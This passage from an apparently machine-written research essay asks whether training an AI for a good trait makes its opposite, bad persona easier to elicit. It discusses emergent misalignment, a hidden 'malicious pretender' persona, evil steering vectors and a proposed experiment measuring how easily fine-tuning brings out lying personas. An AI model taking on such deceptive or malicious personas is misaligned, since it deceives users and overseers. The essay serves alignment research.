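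*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, the initial stage of predicting text, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what kind of character is speaking. Someone who inserts security holes into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes malicious characters more probable.

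This account correctly predicts the somewhat surprising result that training on the same insecure code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned if the user's message explicitly requests insecure code. Supplying what someone asked for is not a sign of malice. The account would also explain why narrow misalignment is hard to learn, since malicious people are common in stories and on the internet, but people who are malicious only about medicine are presumably rare.

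If persona selection is right, training for good should usually make an openly bad character harder to reach. We can see this by treating training as an application of Bayes' rule, P(persona | data) ∝ P(data | persona) × P(persona). In the made-up example below, the training data are good answers that would certainly come from a good character or from a pretender, who is malicious but hides it. An openly malicious character would give these answers with a probability of 1%, and any other character with a probability of 10%. The last two columns show how hard each character is to reach, using Nardo's preferred measure, −log₂ P.

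| Character | Probability before | Probability after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 55% | 3.3 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Openly malicious | 10% | 0.55% | 3.3 bits | 7.5 bits |
| Malicious pretender | 0.1% | 0.55% | 10.0 bits | 7.5 bits |
| Everyone else | 79.9% | 43.9% | 0.3 bits | 1.2 bits |

The openly malicious character becomes much less accessible, but the pretender becomes more accessible. The pretender gives the same good answers as the good character, so both become more likely at the expense of the others. This is probably the best case for a Waluigi effect within the persona selection model, but it is limited. The pretender stays a hundred times less likely than the good character however much of this training the model gets, so its probability never rises above about 1%. We would also learn little about the pretender from a steering vector made from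 openly evil answers. Real training is not exactly Bayesian, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the persona selection model explains what assistants do.

They also mention that assistants early in their post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world and make paperclips, a stock goal of fictional AIs. The bad character is evidently within reach before training for good has had most of its effect. Emergent misalignment may partly be a return to such earlier behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that misaligned models' scores on individual questions had an average correlation of about 0.30 with those of the pre-trained model, although the overall levels usually differed. That would fit signs from other fine-tuning experiments that further training undoes some of the assistant training.

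### The closest comparisons so far

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a before-and-after measurement. The team made vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at many points in the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published intermediate versions. A usable evil vector existed after only 0.22% of pre-training, and vectors from the pre-trained model could still steer the finished chat model, so assistant training did not create the evil direction.

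Moskvoretskii and colleagues also compared how strongly the vectors worked at each later training stage, using a push of fixed size relative to the model's activations. The evil vector's effect didn't fall while the model was learning from example conversations, but it did fall during the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The change was more selective in a second model, Apertus-8B. Most of its evil vectors from pre-training had almost no effect on the chat version, while the vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked.

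By this measure, training for good made an evil character harder to bring out. The measurement wasn't meant to test the Waluigi effect, and it has weaknesses as a test of it. An evil character who enjoys harming people is only one possible opposite of an assistant. Humour might have served as an unrelated control, but steering hardly changed it in the pre-trained OLMo model. The pre-trained models also don't reliably follow instructions, so they were tested using stories about a character called Alex, while the chat models answered in their usual format. Most importantly, a weaker response to a steering vector doesn't establish that prompts or fine-tuning have become less effective.

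*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers pre-trained four models on different mixtures of text about AI, one of which had extra text about well-behaved AI. They then fine-tuned all four on three narrow sets of bad examples. Every model became misaligned, including those that had behaved best beforehand, and the researchers concluded that the pre-training mixture made little difference. The extra good examples gave no real protection, but they also don't seem to have made the opposite character much easier to reach, since the model trained on them should then have been the most vulnerable. Training a model later to act like a good AI could still have a different effect from pre-training it on text about good AI.

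### A before-and-after test

What is missing is a measurement of how much it costs to reach the inverted persona before and after training for the good trait, with unrelated personas as controls. Let C(M, p) be the least prompting or training that makes model M enact persona p. If M₀ is the model without training for the trait and M₁ is the model with it, the saving for each persona is

S(p) = C(M₀, p) − C(M₁, p).

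If the Waluigi effect is real, S should be positive for the inverted persona and larger than for the controls. Suppose that turning a model into a habitual liar takes 400 fine-tuning examples before honesty training and 200 afterwards. If turning it into a pirate, a control persona, goes from 400 examples to 380, honesty training has made lying in particular easier to train. A drop to 200 for the pirate as well would mean only that the model had become easier to change in general.

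A raw pre-trained model would be a poor choice for M₀ because it follows instructions badly, so almost any persona would look easier to prompt after assistant training. A better design is to train several copies of one pre-trained model to follow instructions, then give one copy training in honesty and another an equal amount of training in something irrelevant, such as a fondness for green. The controls should include ordinary characters and a cruel but truthful one, to show whether honesty training makes only lying easier to prompt, or bad behaviour in general.

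Researchers would need to measure prompting and fine-tuning separately. For prompting, they could count how many prompts in a fixed set bring out each persona. The set would include short prompts that just ask for the model's opposite, which would be the most direct test of Nardo's idea that the good persona already contains most of the description of the bad one. For fine-tuning, they could count the examples needed before a judge recognises the persona in half of the answers. They would have to repeat the runs with different random seeds and model sizes, because few open models became consistently misaligned in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments.

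Measurements of how easily prompting and fine-tuning reach the inverted persona could well differ. For example, training a model to refuse harmful roles might make the persona much harder to reach by prompting but no harder to reach by fine-tuning. Ordinary users would then rarely encounter it, but anyone able to train the model could still bring it out easily.
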